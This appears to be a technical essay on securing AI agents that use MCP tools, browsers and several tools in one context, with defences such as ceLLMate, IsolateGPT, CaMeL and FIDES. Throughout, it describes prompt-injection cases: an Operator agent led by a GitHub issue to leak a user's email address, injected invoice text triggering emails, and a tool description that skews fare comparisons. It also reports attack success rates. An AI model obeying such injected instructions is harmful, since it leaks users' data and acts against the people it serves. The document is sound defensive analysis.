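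As the third row shows, this protection fails when the agents share an account, because the converter then has no basis for refusing agent B. Separate tokens would fix that, but they wouldn't stop an injected instruction from making agent A read the contract and send it elsewhere, because agent A is allowed to read it.

Strict binding can also block sharing that users want. Alexander says one advantage of handles is that a user can pass one to a colleague, but a server that accepts a handle only from its creator would refuse the colleague. He compares handles to Google Docs IDs, which identify a document while a separate access list determines who may open it. The converter would need a similar list to admit colleagues without admitting everyone who has seen the ticket.

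A server without authentication cannot check who is calling, so the handle has to serve as the credential. Alexander recommends generating it with at least 128 bits of secure randomness and limiting its lifetime. Anyone who obtains a copy can still use it until it expires.

The old session IDs could have the same weakness. According to Alexander, the session manager in MCP's Python development kit looked up sessions by ID alone, without checking that the caller had created them. However, clients kept session IDs in request headers, where the model didn't see them, while handles appear in conversations and prompts. Copies of handles are therefore much more likely to spread, so checking the caller matters more.

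### Sampling

The July revision also deprecated sampling, a feature that lets a server ask the client's model to generate text. The converter could use it to have agent A's model summarise a page. In its list of changes, the Model Context Protocol project advises that servers call a model provider directly instead. Sampling will keep working for at least twelve months, but new software should not adopt it.

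Once clients drop sampling, tool operators will lose one way to send requests to the agent's own model. But if the converter's operator follows the advice and sends the page to a model provider it chooses, another company will also receive the help desk's data.

### Changes to a tool after approval

Under the old rules, a server could change its tool list during a session. A database server might show its query tool only after the client had connected to a database. Clients could not safely reuse a list from one session in another, so an agent that started 20 sub-agents with access to five servers might need 100 fetches for the sub-agents alone. In the new version, the list must not vary by connection or change as a side effect of another request. The server also specifies how long a copy stays fresh and whether intermediaries may share it among users. If all the sub-agents have the same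 permissions, five fetches are enough.

The list can still differ between users with different permissions, and the provider can change it by deploying a new version. Suppose the staff approve the converter because it is described as storing nothing, and three months later the provider starts keeping copies. If the provider updates the description, the client can detect the change through a notification or when its stored copy of the list expires, and could then ask the staff to approve the tool again. If the description stays the same, the client has no change to detect. With a local server, the engineer could keep running the version she had reviewed.

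Caching can also leave the model with a tool description that doesn't match the code. If the server marks its list of tools as fresh for an hour and the provider deploys a new version after ten minutes, the model may rely on the old description for another 50 minutes while the new code handles its calls.

### Surveys of servers on the public internet

Padilla's August 2026 survey, *Exposed by Design*, tested remote MCP servers that anyone on the internet could reach. Padilla collected candidate addresses from eleven sources, including certificate records, package registries and internet-wide scanners. In four runs between 15 and 24 July, a program attempted an MCP handshake with the candidates and confirmed 640 distinct servers. Padilla then audited 414 of them by examining what they advertised and sending test requests, but left out tests that might have overloaded them.

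| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Audited servers without OAuth | 380 of 414 (91.8%) |
| Servers whose tools required no credential, 21 July run | 106 of 464 (22.8%) |
| Tools offering to run system commands without authentication | 687 across the 640 servers |
| Servers confirmed on 21 July but missing on 24 July | 193 of 464 (41.6%) |
| Vulnerabilities reported to maintainers | 68 |

The 91.8% figure may include servers that require a fixed token or key instead of OAuth, so it doesn't measure how many servers were open to everyone. It probably also overstates how rare OAuth is, because Padilla excluded servers that rejected the initial unauthenticated requests, and servers with working authentication are especially likely to reject them.

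*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) covers a larger set of 7,973 live servers, which the researchers found through two security search engines. They classified 40.55% as having no authentication, 29% as using a fixed token or key, and 30.45% as using OAuth. About 70% therefore lacked OAuth, well below Padilla's figure. The share of completely open servers also differs, at 41% in this survey and 23% in Padilla's, so neither number is a reliable estimate for all remote servers. Both groups collected their data before the final July revision.

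Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, put online without authentication by mistake. Anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and addresses. The 687 command tools that Padilla counted are more worrying in principle, but the count is based on the tools' advertised functions, and Padilla did not try to take over the machines behind them.

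OAuth did not guarantee good protection either. Zhou and colleagues found at least one flaw in each of the 119 OAuth servers they could test fully, and 325 flaws in total. In 96.6% of these servers, the flaws involved dynamic client registration, which lets unknown clients register automatically. The researchers had selected servers that offered this feature, so the rate doesn't apply to OAuth servers in general. The July revision deprecated dynamic registration, and the preferred method is now for a client to identify itself by the address of a document describing it.

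Neither survey shows how often remote tools change after approval. Padilla requested each tool list twice, either 30 seconds apart or with a tool call in between, and looked for unannounced changes in the tools' names or argument formats. But the results group these changes with suspicious text in tool descriptions, in a single category of 47 servers. The test also could not detect a tool that kept its name and argument format but began to handle data differently.

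Remote tools are harder to track because 41.6% of servers disappeared within three days. Padilla attributes this mainly to short-lived deployments, though some may only have been offline during the second scan. If a vulnerable server returns at a new address, a client that identifies servers by address cannot recognise it.

One of the vulnerabilities closely resembles the danger in the help desk's converter. A document-processing server had a tool that fetched any web address it received, including an internal address where cloud machines obtain their credentials. Requests to that address took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a control request, so Padilla concluded that the server was trying to connect. Padilla did not retrieve any credentials. Restricting the tool to approved domains fixed the flaw, but a customer of a remote service cannot make that change itself.

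## Working through a browser or a desktop

Some services have no MCP server or other interface for programs. Suppose one of the help desk's suppliers publishes invoices only on a billing website. A clerk asks an agent to find customer A's latest invoice there and type the total into the ticket database, which staff also use through a web page. The agent uses both sites much as the clerk would. Its program captures the current page, as a screenshot or as the page's underlying structure, and the model chooses an action such as clicking or typing text. The browser performs the action, which usually sends a request to the site, and the program captures the page again.

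Named functions are easier to control than clicks. If the ticket database offered a function called `delete_ticket`, the agent's program could refuse to call it. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same click can read an email or delete it, depending on what is at that spot on the screen. A web page also lets the agent do everything the clerk may do, while a tool's developer can give the agent only the few functions it needs.

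The credential is also broader. When the clerk signs in to a website, the site gives her browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with later requests. An OAuth token can have scopes that limit it to reading, but a sign-in cookie usually carries all the clerk's rights on the site. The browser attaches the cookie automatically, so the agent can use those rights without seeing it.

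Named functions carry their own risks. OpenAI warns that site tools, a feature of its ChatGPT desktop app, may expose functions that a web page doesn't have and create new risks of data leaks and prompt injection. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* still advises users to choose a connected app over the browser when the app can do the task directly.

### How an agent crosses the same-origin rule

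A web origin is the combination of a protocol, a host name and a port. Under the same-origin rule, a browser generally prevents code from one origin from reading the pages and data of another. So the clerk can keep the billing site and her webmail open together without a script on the billing site being able to read her mail.

The agent reads one page into its context window and types into another, as the clerk asked. Each site receives an ordinary request with a valid cookie. The browser enforces its rule throughout, but the rule doesn't stop the agent because the agent is not a script on either site. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, warns that a compromised agent with no limits on where it can act effectively bypasses Site Isolation, Chrome's mechanism for keeping websites apart.

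Meng and colleagues describe a real attack of this kind on Operator, an earlier OpenAI browser agent. A user asked it to investigate an issue on GitHub, where anyone can post. Text in the issue led the agent to go to Hacker News, where the user was logged in, and then send the user's private email address to a site the attacker controlled. The attack did not require a flaw in the browser or in either legitimate site. If each site counts as a tool, the design lost both the separation between tools and the confinement of data flow.

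### Four places to run the browser

A browser profile is a set of cookies, history and settings that a browser stores together. An agent can use the clerk's own profile, a separate profile on her computer, a fresh remote browser for each task, or a whole remote desktop. Where the browser runs largely determines what else the agent can reach, although some products can connect the remote computer to the clerk's.

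| Design | Cookies | Downloads | Clipboard | Local network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's own profile | The user's, with all her sign-ins | Saved on her computer | Hers | Hers |
| Separate local profile | Its own | Saved on her computer | Hers | Hers |
| Fresh remote browser | None at the start, deleted at the end | Saved remotely, deleted at the end | The remote machine's | The provider's |
| Remote desktop | Its own, usually kept between tasks | Saved on the remote disk | Shared by the desktop's applications | The provider's |

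Google's auto browse, launched in January (Bloomberg, *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, 2026), works in the user's own Chrome. The clerk doesn't have to sign in again, but without further limits the agent could also use her webmail and every other site where she is logged in. According to *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), an agent in a company that uses Chrome's access controls cannot access or export data that the employee isn't authorized to. This limits the agent to the employee's own rights, but those are usually far wider than one task needs.

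A separate browser profile reduces the number of accounts the agent can reach. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes from March 2026 describe a version of its browser that gives each ChatGPT account its own cookies, history and bookmarks. If the clerk uses the agent's profile to sign in only to the billing site and the ticket database, an injected instruction to open her webmail will lead to a login page. But the profile is still on her computer, so the agent may be able to open an internal office page that is open to anyone on the network, or paste into a web form whatever she last copied.

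A remote browser removes those local connections, but it may still keep data from earlier tasks. Under OpenAI's July 2026 instructions, ChatGPT's cloud browser could save cookies but was limited to public pages and couldn't sign in to accounts. OpenAI added a sign-in form on 25 August, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*. The browser still doesn't use the cookies, saved passwords or open tabs on the user's device, but it now stays signed in between tasks until the sign-in expires or the user clears it.

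The form sends the password straight to the remote browser without showing it to the model, so the model cannot repeat it to a stranger. The account can still be misused, because the session remains open afterwards. Notebookcheck notes that the session cookie is enough to enter the account without the password or the second factor.

A remote desktop has other applications besides the browser. Those applications may also be able to read the disk where a file downloaded from the billing site is saved, and the browser's same-origin rule doesn't apply to them. The desktop can still be well separated from the clerk's laptop, provided she doesn't link the two.

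| Guarantee | Own profile | Separate profile | Fresh remote browser | Remote desktop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host protection | Partial, since downloads arrive on the user's computer | Partial, for the same reason | Yes, for the user's computer | Yes, unless the user links her computer |
| Separation between agents | No, if they share the profile | Yes, with a profile each | Yes | Yes, with a desktop each |
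| Separation between tools | No | No | No | No |
| Limited authority | No | Fewer accounts, full rights in each | Only the task's accounts, full rights in each | Full rights in accounts that accumulate |
| Confined data flow | No | No | No | No |
| Attribution | Weak, since sites see only the user | Weak, unless the agent has its own accounts | Better if the browser signs its requests | Better if the browser signs its requests |

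The entries for separation between agents cover only what the browser or desktop stores. If agents A and B sign in to the same ticket database, they still share its contents.

A cookie identifies only the clerk, so signed requests help with attribution. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains that the cloud browser adds a cryptographic signature to each request, which a site can check against a public key. The billing site could then record that ChatGPT, rather than the clerk, used her account, but the signature doesn't identify the particular agent or task. Chrome instead tags entries in the user's browsing history for background pages that the agent visited, which helps the clerk but not the billing site.

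### Limiting which sites the agent can use

None of the four designs confines data flow by itself, because the model reads every page into one context and the browser can send text to any site. Google's design for Chrome, which Parker described in December 2025, adds limits for each task. A gating function selects the relevant origins and sorts them into read-only origins, which the agent can only read, and read-writable origins, where it can also click and type. The gating function doesn't see untrusted web content, so an injected instruction can't reach it directly.

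For the clerk's task, the billing site would be read-only and the ticket database read-writable. Her webmail would be in neither set. If the billing page contained an advertisement from another origin, Chrome would not show it to the model. The agent could still propose a new site, but a separate model would first check that it was relevant. A web address can carry private data, so Chrome also accepts an address written by the model only if it is known and public.

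Another model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. It receives only a description of the action, not the page, so it is harder to manipulate but has less information to judge by. Chrome also prompts the user before visiting certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signing in with a saved password, and the agent is meant to pause before making payments or sending messages. Parker gives no figures for how often these defences stop an attack.

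The first release tracked only the read-writable set, so it did not distinguish sites where the agent may act from sites it may only read. Berschadski's August 2026 account still describes limiting the agent to origins relevant to the task, but does not mention a read-only set. It is unclear whether Chrome now enforces one.

OpenAI leaves more of this choice to the user. By default, its cloud browser asks for approval before opening a new website. Users can instead let ChatGPT review the address and ask only if it looks unsafe, or they can allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. Even on an approved site, ChatGPT is designed to ask separately before consequential actions, such as a payment.

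Per-site limits are too coarse for some tasks. The ticket database is one origin, so permission to type a total into customer A's ticket would also let the agent open or delete customer B's tickets. The design also deliberately permits data to move from readable sites to writable ones. If customer A can read comments on its own ticket, an injected instruction could make the agent copy customer B's details there without leaving the approved sites.

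### Rules about requests instead of clicks

A rule about clicks could in theory be finer-grained, but it would be hard to write. The same screen coordinates mean different things after the page scrolls or on a monitor with another resolution. An agent can also reach the same page in many ways. In a preliminary experiment, Meng and colleagues blocked an agent from navigating directly to Hacker News, and it got there through a search engine. A page can also change after a program checks a click but before the browser performs it. Rashidi regards this as the same underlying problem as a change to an MCP tool after approval, since in both cases something changes between being checked and being used.

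ceLLMate, the system that Meng and colleagues built, checks the requests that the browser sends. However the agent places an order, the shop's server has to receive a request to place it. The process has five steps.

1. A website's developers publish an agent sitemap, which matches types of web request to named actions. On Amazon, a particular request means `PlaceOrder`.
2. The developers, or another trusted party such as a company administrator, write policies that allow an action, deny it, or allow it under a condition.
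3. A model reads the user's task, predicts which websites it needs, and selects the smallest sufficient set of policies for each. It sees no web pages at this stage.
4. The user reviews the selection and confirms it. The permissions then stay fixed unless the user changes them.
5. A Chrome extension intercepts each request, looks up the action and allows or blocks it.

A user could, for example, let an agent check out on Amazon only if the total is at most $50. That rule alone would allow two orders of $49, so ceLLMate can also count orders and block any after the first. The request doesn't include the total, so the extension has to read it from the page and could get an outdated figure if the agent moves too fast. The prototype slows the agent's actions to reduce this risk.

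Meng and colleagues tested the enforcement on two tasks from WASP, a benchmark of prompt injection against browser agents. The tasks were to comment on an issue and to upvote one in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. WASP's own attacks succeeded less than 17% of the time against every model the researchers tried, which made them a weak test. The researchers therefore assumed that an attacker already had full control of the agent, and wrote 12 scripts that directly attempted the benchmark's GitLab attack goals, such as deleting a project or stealing an access token. ceLLMate selected permission to read and write issues, and blocked all 12 scripts.

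This is good evidence that the extension enforces its rules, but every script attempted something the policy forbade. The researchers left out WASP's Reddit attacks, which mostly use permitted comments for phishing or harassment. ceLLMate doesn't examine what a permitted comment says or track where its text came from, so it would not stop the agent from copying customer B's details into a ticket the agent is allowed to edit.

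The result also depends on selecting the right policies. In a separate test on 209 shopping, travel and software tasks, three models from 2025 chose exactly the right set 94% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of task. On 32 shopping tasks that also required a value such as a price limit, they got both the policies and the values right in 81% to 97% of cases. Some errors granted too much permission and others too little. For example, one model confused a wishlist with a shopping cart. A user who reads the selection carefully can correct these mistakes at step 4.

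A series of GitLab page visits took 13.93 seconds without the extension and between 7.25% and 15% longer with it. The delay grew as the sitemap grew from 100 to 300 entries. An agent usually spends much longer waiting for its model, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

ceLLMate's reliance on sitemaps is a bigger limitation. The researchers wrote a 51-entry sitemap for GitLab by hand, and websites would have to update such files as their sites change. If a sitemap is incomplete or wrong, the agent has only the protection it had before ceLLMate was added. ceLLMate also doesn't check WebSockets, connections that many sites use for live updates, and it assumes that the agent can't change browser settings or open local files. An agent with a full remote desktop would violate that assumption unless it were restricted further.

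### Sessions and rights in Dots and Muse

Dots are personal agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026. Each has its own computer and works across the apps its user connects, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots* describes that computer as an isolated virtual machine in the cloud, separate from the user's laptop unless the user permits a connection. A dot with that permission can control the user's PC, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*.

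A dot can therefore reach an account either through a connected app or by signing in with its browser. For apps, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that a user's settings determine when ChatGPT may read data or act, but do not change its access rights at the service. If the clerk connects a mailbox with the right to delete messages and tells ChatGPT to ask first, ChatGPT still has that right, and only OpenAI's software stops it from deleting messages without asking. OpenAI does restrict the research that dots do unprompted in the background to read-only tools, which can't send messages, change content in apps, or control a browser or computer.

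Dots have been able to use saved logins since 2 December. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) reports that the user approves the login once and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires. The user must take over for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money. Clearing cookies signs the dot out but doesn't clear its memory. Dots share memories with ChatGPT, and users currently can't view or delete a dot's individual memories. A dot with separate cookies may therefore still start a task with information from earlier ones.

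A misunderstood permission can expose data without any attack. In Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you*, the YouTuber Matt Robb described how Muse, Meta's personal agent, gave out his home address while selling items on Facebook Marketplace. Muse had drafted a message that included the pickup address, and Robb expected it to check with him each time before sending it. He had chosen "allow always" instead of "allow one time", so Muse sent the address to everyone who made an offer.

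Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., installed Muse's Mac app and found that Muse could read his text messages, although he believed he had denied it access. The app had copied the messages from his computer. Meta executive David Singleton replied that syncing messages was optional, but Aten said he had never knowingly agreed to it. Muse also has a virtual machine, but the address and the messages could be disclosed without an escape from it because they moved through connections that Meta's software treated as approved.

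## Several tools feeding one model's context

Suppose the help desk gives agent A an email tool. The agent now uses a converter on one company's servers, a mail service on another's, and the ticket database in the help desk's own data centre. None of these services can read another's memory or files, and each accepts only its own token. But a line in a converted invoice can still make the agent send an email, because the model reads the invoice in the same context window where it decides what to send.

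The converter can reach the mail service indirectly through the shared context, bypassing every boundary between their machines. The mail service receives a well-formed request with a valid token and can't detect that a stranger's invoice prompted the request. Running the tools on separate machines protects the hosts but doesn't isolate the tools from each other. Zhang and colleagues compare the mixing of instructions and data in the model's context to the way computers store code and data in the same memory, which they consider a root cause of software vulnerabilities.

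A tool can influence the others before the agent calls it, because the program puts every tool's description into the context at the start. Jing and colleagues point out that these descriptions can affect which tool the model chooses.

Tools can also interfere with each other when nobody is attacking. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) describes a GPT-4 system with two apps. The fiction-writing app's description told the model to treat every request as a story prompt, while the symptom checker's description told it to be factual. When a user reported fatigue and persistent pain, the system tried to follow both instructions and mixed a story into the diagnosis.

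Pirch and colleagues compared four agents with operating systems in May 2026 and found that none deliberately isolates one tool call from the next. Some separation can occur by accident when an agent summarises a long conversation and drops part of a tool's output, but the summary can also preserve an injected instruction. Pirch and colleagues propose giving each tool call its own context, with only the data it needs and explicit channels for input and output.

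### An experiment with a hostile server

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) measured how much damage one hostile MCP server can do to the others connected to the same model. The tests used five servers: four that handled files, code repositories, a database and messages in the workplace chat service Slack, and the hostile one, which the researchers wrote themselves. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

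The 847 attack scenarios included 312 from InjecAgent and 398 from AgentDojo, two existing benchmarks of prompt injection. The researchers wrote the other 137 to test features specific to MCP. For attacks that spread from one server to another, they compared three levels of isolation:

| Flows between servers | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted, the MCP default | 61.3% | 94.2% |
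| Only with the user's approval | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| None | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Asking the user roughly halved the success rate of attacks and lowered the share of tasks completed by 6.8 percentage points. Forbidding all flows between servers stopped most of the remaining attacks, but about a third of the tasks that had worked without restrictions then failed.

The middle row assumes that users review each prompt carefully, but Maloyan and Namiot warn that people may click "Allow" out of habit. The researchers also tried instructing the model never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation. This written rule was weaker than the prompts, and attacks still succeeded in 47.2% of cases. The rule was only more text in the context, where it competed with the injected instructions.

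Attack success also rose with the number of connected servers when an attacker controlled one of them. It was 47.8% with one server, 58.4% with two, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five. With five servers, the attack compromised the operation of other servers in 72.4% of cases. Disconnecting tools that a task doesn't need should therefore help, but nearly half of the attacks succeeded with only one server connected.

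These percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The models and the version of MCP date from 2024, and the July 2026 revision has since deprecated sampling, the feature with the highest attack success in the study, at 67.2%. The researchers also ran the scenarios with direct function calls instead of MCP, and attacks that spread between tools succeeded in only 19.7% of cases. They blame MCP's lack of boundaries for the difference. But direct calls normally put their results into one context too, so the shared context alone doesn't explain the gap, and the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

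Maloyan and Namiot propose AttestMCP, an extension that verifies servers' declared capabilities, authenticates their messages and asks the user before data pass between servers. Because AttestMCP relies on user approval by default, its attack success rate should be the 31.7% in the table above. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they report 8.7%, the rate when no data may flow between servers. The results therefore don't establish that any one setting had both 8.7% attack success and 87.4% task completion.

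### A separate context for each tool

One remedy is to stop the tools from sharing a context. Wu and colleagues built IsolateGPT, which gives each app its own model instance and memory. Together, the app, model and memory form a spoke, and every spoke connects to a central hub.

1. A planning model in the hub reads the request and the descriptions of the installed apps. It decides that the email app should handle the task and may need the drive app.
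2. The hub starts the email spoke. With the user's permission, it passes on the request and any data the app needs.
3. The email app's model works out that it needs a file. It can't contact the drive app directly, so its spoke asks the hub for a function that retrieves files.
4. The hub compares this request with its own plan and asks the user to approve it. If the plan didn't predict the request, the dialog includes a warning.
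5. The hub sends the request to the drive spoke in a fixed format. It returns the file the same way, after the user approves again.

Ordinary code routes the messages between hub and spokes, so text inside a message can't change where it is delivered. One app's text can enter another app's context only as a message in a declared format. Code can check a date or a number, but it can't reliably recognise a malicious instruction in free text, so for free text the design depends on the user.

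It also assumes that the host system is trustworthy and that somebody has vetted the app descriptions. It does not cover attacks within a single app, so a hostile email can still take over the email app's own model, although the app needs the user's consent before it sends anything.

Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks against IsolateGPT and against a version without isolation. Without isolation, 20.2% succeeded. With isolation, 7.6% reached a permission dialog, each with a warning, so at most 7.6% would have succeeded even if users had approved everything. The study didn't test how real users respond to the warnings.

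The two versions completed ordinary tasks equally well. When several apps had to work together, both gave the correct final answer 95% of the time. IsolateGPT added less than 30% to the response time for about three-quarters of the queries, but queries that used several apps took 65.3 seconds on average instead of 30.3. IsolateGPT also cost 1.85 times as much to run on a sample of queries. The speed tests granted every permission automatically, so they leave out the time a user would spend reading dialogs.

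Some tasks need results from several tools in one place. In another test, a user wanted the cheaper of two taxi rides, and one app's description included an instruction to add $10 to its rival's fare. The attack worked in the shared context but failed in IsolateGPT, because the instruction stayed in its own app's spoke. To compare the fares, IsolateGPT sent both answers to an extra spoke that had a model but no app. That spoke's context contained both answers but neither app's description, and the spoke could reach other apps only through the hub.

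### A planner that never reads untrusted text

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) lets tools exchange data but keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. One model plans, and a second, called the quarantined model, reads untrusted text but has no tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) explains the method in detail. Suppose a member of staff asks agent A to summarise ticket 481 and email the summary to Alice, the contact at customer A.

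1. The planning model reads the request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short Python program that fetches the ticket, has the quarantined model summarise it and emails the result to Alice.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores the ticket's text in a variable that the planning model never reads.
3. The interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary in a second variable.
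4. The interpreter checks the email call against a security policy and, if the policy allows it, sends the email.

The plan is complete before the ticket arrives, so an instruction in the ticket can't add a second email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning the agent can follow only a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted text may determine which of the plan's branches the program takes, but it can't add a new one.

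It can also change the data in a call that the plan permits. If the program took the recipient's address from the ticket, the ticket's author could choose who received the email. CaMeL guards against this by attaching capabilities to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension of CaMeL, the capabilities record where a value came from and who may read it. Policies written as Python functions use this record to allow or deny each call. For example, a policy could refuse to send a ticket to anyone who isn't on the ticket's list of readers.

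The guarantee has limits that matter when outside companies supply the tools. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that CaMeL assumes the user, the planning model and the tools themselves are trustworthy, and that only the data the tools retrieve may be hostile. CaMeL therefore doesn't defend against a malicious instruction in a tool's description, which the planning model reads. The attacker in Maloyan and Namiot's experiment controlled a whole server and could have written such a description.

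CaMeL also protects only one agent at a time, so an agent can defeat it by passing untrusted text to a sub-agent as an instruction. Garby and colleagues showed that even within one agent, repeated attempts in a loop can reveal a secret.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo they had extended to multi-agent systems. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and in 0.2% when each agent ran it separately. They set no data policies, so this result measures only how well CaMeL's fixed plan resists attack.

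According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance, but Kolluri and colleagues report that CaMeL and similar defences reduce task completion on that benchmark by up to 30%. A fixed plan is a particular problem for a request such as "do the tasks listed in this email", because the planning model can't list the steps without reading the email.

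### Labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft. FIDES attaches a label to every piece of data and checks the labels before each tool call. It lets the model choose its next step as the task proceeds, whereas CaMeL fixes the whole plan in advance.

Each label has two parts. The first is integrity, which is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The second is the set of people who may read the data. When the system derives new data from two existing pieces, it combines their labels:

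$$(i_1, R_1) \sqcup (i_2, R_2) = (i_1 \sqcup i_2,\; R_1 \cap R_2)$$

Here *i* stands for integrity and *R* for the set of readers. The combined integrity is U if either piece is untrusted. Only people who may read both pieces may read the result.

Two policies use these labels. The trusted-action policy allows a consequential call only if the decision to make it came from trusted data. It can also require particular arguments, such as an email address, to be trusted. The permitted-flow policy allows data to leave only if every recipient is permitted to read it. Suppose the help desk applies both policies to outgoing email, and the staff member again asks for a summary of ticket 481 to be emailed to Alice.

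1. The request is trusted and contains nothing secret, so its label is (T, everyone). The model's context starts with the same label.
2. The agent fetches the ticket. Customer A wrote it, and only Alice and the help desk's staff may read it, so its label is (U, {Alice, staff}).
3. If the ticket's text entered the context, the context would become untrusted. FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
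4. The model asks a quarantined model to summarise the variable. The summary goes into a second variable and inherits the ticket's label.
5. The model requests an email to Alice with the second variable as the body. The decision and the address come from the staff member's request, so both are trusted. Alice is one of the permitted readers, and the email goes out.

Small changes to the flow produce different results:

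| Change | Decision to send | Who may read the body | Recipient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | T | Alice, staff | Alice | Passes both policies |
| The model reads the ticket and obeys an injected instruction | U | Alice, staff | A stranger | Fails both |
| The model reads the ticket but does what the staff member asked | U | Alice, staff | Alice | Fails trusted action |
| The summary also covers a ticket from customer B | T | Staff | Alice | Fails permitted flow |

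The third row shows a false alarm. The email is harmless, but the labels record only that untrusted text could have influenced the decision. The fourth row shows how the labels protect customer B even without an attack. If only Bob and the staff may read customer B's ticket, the staff are the only people who may read both tickets.

FIDES can let the model learn a little about a variable without reading all of it. Suppose the agent should open a refund case only if the ticket asks for one. The quarantined model can answer only yes or no, and a policy can permit the agent to act on that answer. An attacker could then cause or prevent a refund case, but couldn't make the agent do something else.

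The labels don't make the untrusted content correct. A ticket could contain instructions that lead the quarantined model to write an empty summary, and Alice would receive it. A stricter policy could require the body to be trusted as well, but it would block every accurate summary of a customer's ticket.

The formal guarantee, called explicit secrecy, covers direct flows of data. For any series of steps, changing the secret data must not change what an outsider can observe. The guarantee doesn't cover what the outsider can infer from the agent's choice of steps. For example, whether an email arrives could reveal something about a ticket. Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference would rule this out, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive. In practice, once the agent had used a tool that might read secret data, it could use almost no tool that writes public data.

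Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent, which put every result into its context. An existing defence, which removes unneeded tools before the agent reads any data, reduced this to 20. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes against FIDES with policy checks, but the researchers inspected these and judged that none was a real violation.

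No injections succeeded against the basic agent either once it used the same labels and policy checks. The checks alone stopped these attacks, and the variables mainly helped the agent finish more tasks with the checks in place.

The perfect score depends on correct labels. AgentDojo doesn't include labels, so the researchers marked as untrusted every data field that at least one of its attacks used. This is a fair test of the enforcement, but a company wouldn't know in advance which fields an attacker would choose. Rashidi found a similar gap in a survey of agent security research. Every enforcement mechanism in the survey relied on an honest policy author, and none dealt with mistakes in the policies. Like CaMeL, FIDES also depends on tools and their descriptions being trustworthy.

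Microsoft (2026) has added FIDES to its developer toolkit, Agent Framework, as an experimental feature. According to Microsoft, FIDES's confidentiality labels can be public, private or tied to a user's identity. The help desk would need the identity labels to keep customer A's tickets apart from customer B's, because both are private.

### What separation costs

People connect several tools to one agent so that it can combine them. According to Maloyan and Namiot, MCP is deliberately designed to favour combining tools over isolating them. In their example, an agent reads a configuration file through one server and then queries a database through another, which complete isolation would prevent. Separating tools would defeat the purpose of connecting them if every useful task needed one tool's output to influence the next call.

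The tests on AgentDojo suggest that many tasks need less than that. Costa and colleagues sorted the benchmark's tasks by whether the agent had to read untrusted data to choose its next step. Only 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks required this, compared with 43.8% of the banking tasks and 42.9% of the Slack tasks. In the rest, the agent could choose its calls from the request alone and pass the data along unread, as in the email to Alice.

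Maloyan and Namiot's strictest setting stopped all data from moving between servers, whereas CaMeL and FIDES let data move but stop untrusted text from choosing the action. This difference helps explain why the strictest setting reduced task completion so much. The studies used different tasks, so their completion rates aren't directly comparable, but the 61.8% figure shouldn't be taken as an unavoidable result of separating tools.

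FIDES still completed fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. These are the results with GPT-4o when nobody was attacking:

| Tasks | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

In the travel tasks, the policies allowed many tools even in an untrusted context, so the checks didn't hurt the basic agent's performance. FIDES did worse there because GPT-4o often used the variables incorrectly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. With the policy checks off, FIDES with o1 performed only 6.3% worse than the basic agent across all tasks. A better model can therefore recover much of the performance lost to handling variables, though it can't complete tasks that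 the policies are meant to block.

Kolluri and colleagues, who include several of the FIDES researchers, argue that such comparisons are unfair to the protected agents. Many real products ask a person to approve every consequential action. The earlier tests let the unprotected agent act as if it had all those approvals, while the protected agent had to finish without any. Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted how many approvals each design would need.

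With the model o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed an average of 48.2 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed. Adding labels to the same agent reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES needed 18.8, with similar completion rates. Without human help, the agent that always asks could complete 24.3% of the tasks and FIDES could complete 50.1%. Prudentia, a new design that tells the model about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them, reached 59.1%.

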